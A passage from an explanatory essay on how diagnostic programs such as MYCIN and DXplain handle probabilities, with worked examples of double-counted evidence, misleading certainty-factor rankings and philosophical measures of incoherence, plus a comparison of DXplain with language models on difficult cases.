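Suppose ten independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 2, so their combined ratio is 1,024. If an expert misjudges each ratio by a factor of 1.5, too high or too low at random, the combined ratio will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6. But if the ten findings are all copies of one finding, the correct ratio is 2, and a program that multiplies all ten ratios gets a result 512 times too high.

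Certainty factors cause structural errors because their formulas make fixed assumptions about how pieces of evidence are related, so the noise experiments do little to justify using them. Every noisy network could still explain away a finding, for example, whereas MYCIN's formulas can't do this even with perfect inputs. But not every structural error is serious. When Pradhan and colleagues tested their network on patients who had diseases missing from it, performance fell only modestly.

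### When the exact probability matters

The meningitis study tested a task in which many errors do little harm, because a doctor can treat several possible infections at once. Other tasks depend more on accurate probabilities.

Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease, and a blood test is positive in 90 percent of patients with the disease and 5 percent of those without it. A second test reacts to the same substance, so the two tests always agree. After two positive results, the probability of disease is 15 percent, the same as after one. A program that assumes the tests are independent gives 77 percent.

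If the treatment is risky enough to be worth giving only when the probability of disease is above 20 percent, the program will recommend it for everyone who tests positive. That is 585 out of every 10,000 patients, 495 of whom don't have the disease.

The error also affects the choice of the next test. Suppose a third test is as accurate as the others and really is independent of them. A positive result would raise the probability from 15 to 77 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 2 percent, so the third test should decide the treatment. Only about 106 patients would then be treated, and 81 of them would have the disease. But the program starts from 77 percent, so it calculates that a negative result would leave the probability at 26 percent, still above the threshold. Since neither result would change its recommendation, the third test appears to have no value.

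Yu and colleagues did not evaluate MYCIN's advice about further tests, so their study provides no evidence that it avoided this kind of mistake.

A program that ranks hypotheses by certainty factors can place a rare disease above a more probable one. Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 10 for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, and a ratio of 5 for one that affects 1 in 10. Under Heckerman's definition the certainty factors are 0.9 and 0.8, so the rare disease ranks first. Given the finding, its probability is only 1 percent, compared with 36 percent for the common one. This ranking would mislead a surgeon who has to choose one operation.

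Patients with several diseases are even harder to diagnose, because the doctor also needs to know how many of the top-ranked diseases to treat. In the comparison with autopsies, the parallel rule could make dozens of diseases look likely.

### Does less incoherence mean more accuracy?

If incoherent systems can diagnose well, perhaps what matters is how incoherent they are. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compared several measures that philosophers have proposed and favoured two related ones. One uses the sure loss from bets, adjusted for the size of the stakes, and the other uses the distance to the nearest coherent set of beliefs.

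The doctor in the earlier example has degrees of belief of 0.7 for appendicitis and 0.5 against it. The nearest coherent beliefs, measured by squared distance, are 0.6 and 0.4. Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved that moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs improves accuracy whatever the truth is, even if one stops partway. If the doctor moves halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.325 if the patient has appendicitis, and from 0.74 to 0.725 if not.

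In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises the argument as showing that some nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce the sure loss from bets. The guarantee doesn't cover every change to coherent beliefs, and a switch to 0.01 and 0.99, for example, could make the doctor far less accurate.

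Removing incoherence can also improve accuracy very little. In the earlier example with three diseases, odds-likelihood updating gave probabilities of 0.72, 0.33 and 0.05, which add up to 1.10. Subtracting about 0.03 from each gives the nearest coherent beliefs, but reduces the total squared error by only about 0.003.

By contrast, the program that counts the same blood test twice gives a 77 percent probability of disease and a 23 percent probability of no disease. These add up to 1, so its degree of incoherence is zero, yet its estimate of disease is wrong by 62 percentage points. Measuring incoherence would miss this dangerous error, though it would detect the harmless one in the three-disease example. For a diagnostic program, the accuracy of the probabilities matters much more than their coherence.

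Requiring coherence can even reduce accuracy when a reasoner has limited time. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* discusses a shortcut for judging which of two cities is larger. The reasoner checks clues, such as whether a city has an airport, from most to least reliable, and stops at the first clue that favors one city. Waiting until one city is ahead by two clues should usually be more accurate, because a single misleading clue can no longer decide the answer. But it can produce circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, which stopping at the first difference never does.

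The paper also argues that people do better with a variety of shortcuts suited to different problems, though these may give conflicting answers. These examples are plausible, but they don't measure how often the tradeoff occurs. They show that someone who can't do the full calculation may have reason to accept some incoherence, but they don't show that any particular incoherent formula is a good choice.

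### Heuristic scores in current software

Some diagnostic software still uses scores that only resemble probabilities. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, covers more than 2,680 diseases and ranks them with what its developers call "quasiprobabilistic" algorithms. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in its top 25 in 72 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain.

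The test measured only whether the right disease was on a long list, so it would not have detected most errors in the scores. Feldman and colleagues traced some of DXplain's nine misses to missing or incorrect medical knowledge. In others, a rare disease had only vague symptoms, and DXplain ranked common diseases higher, as a probabilistic program would also tend to do. The study's language models date from early 2024 and are now well behind. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested newer ones, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 laboratory-medicine cases, but compared them only with one another, so their study doesn't show how DXplain would compare.
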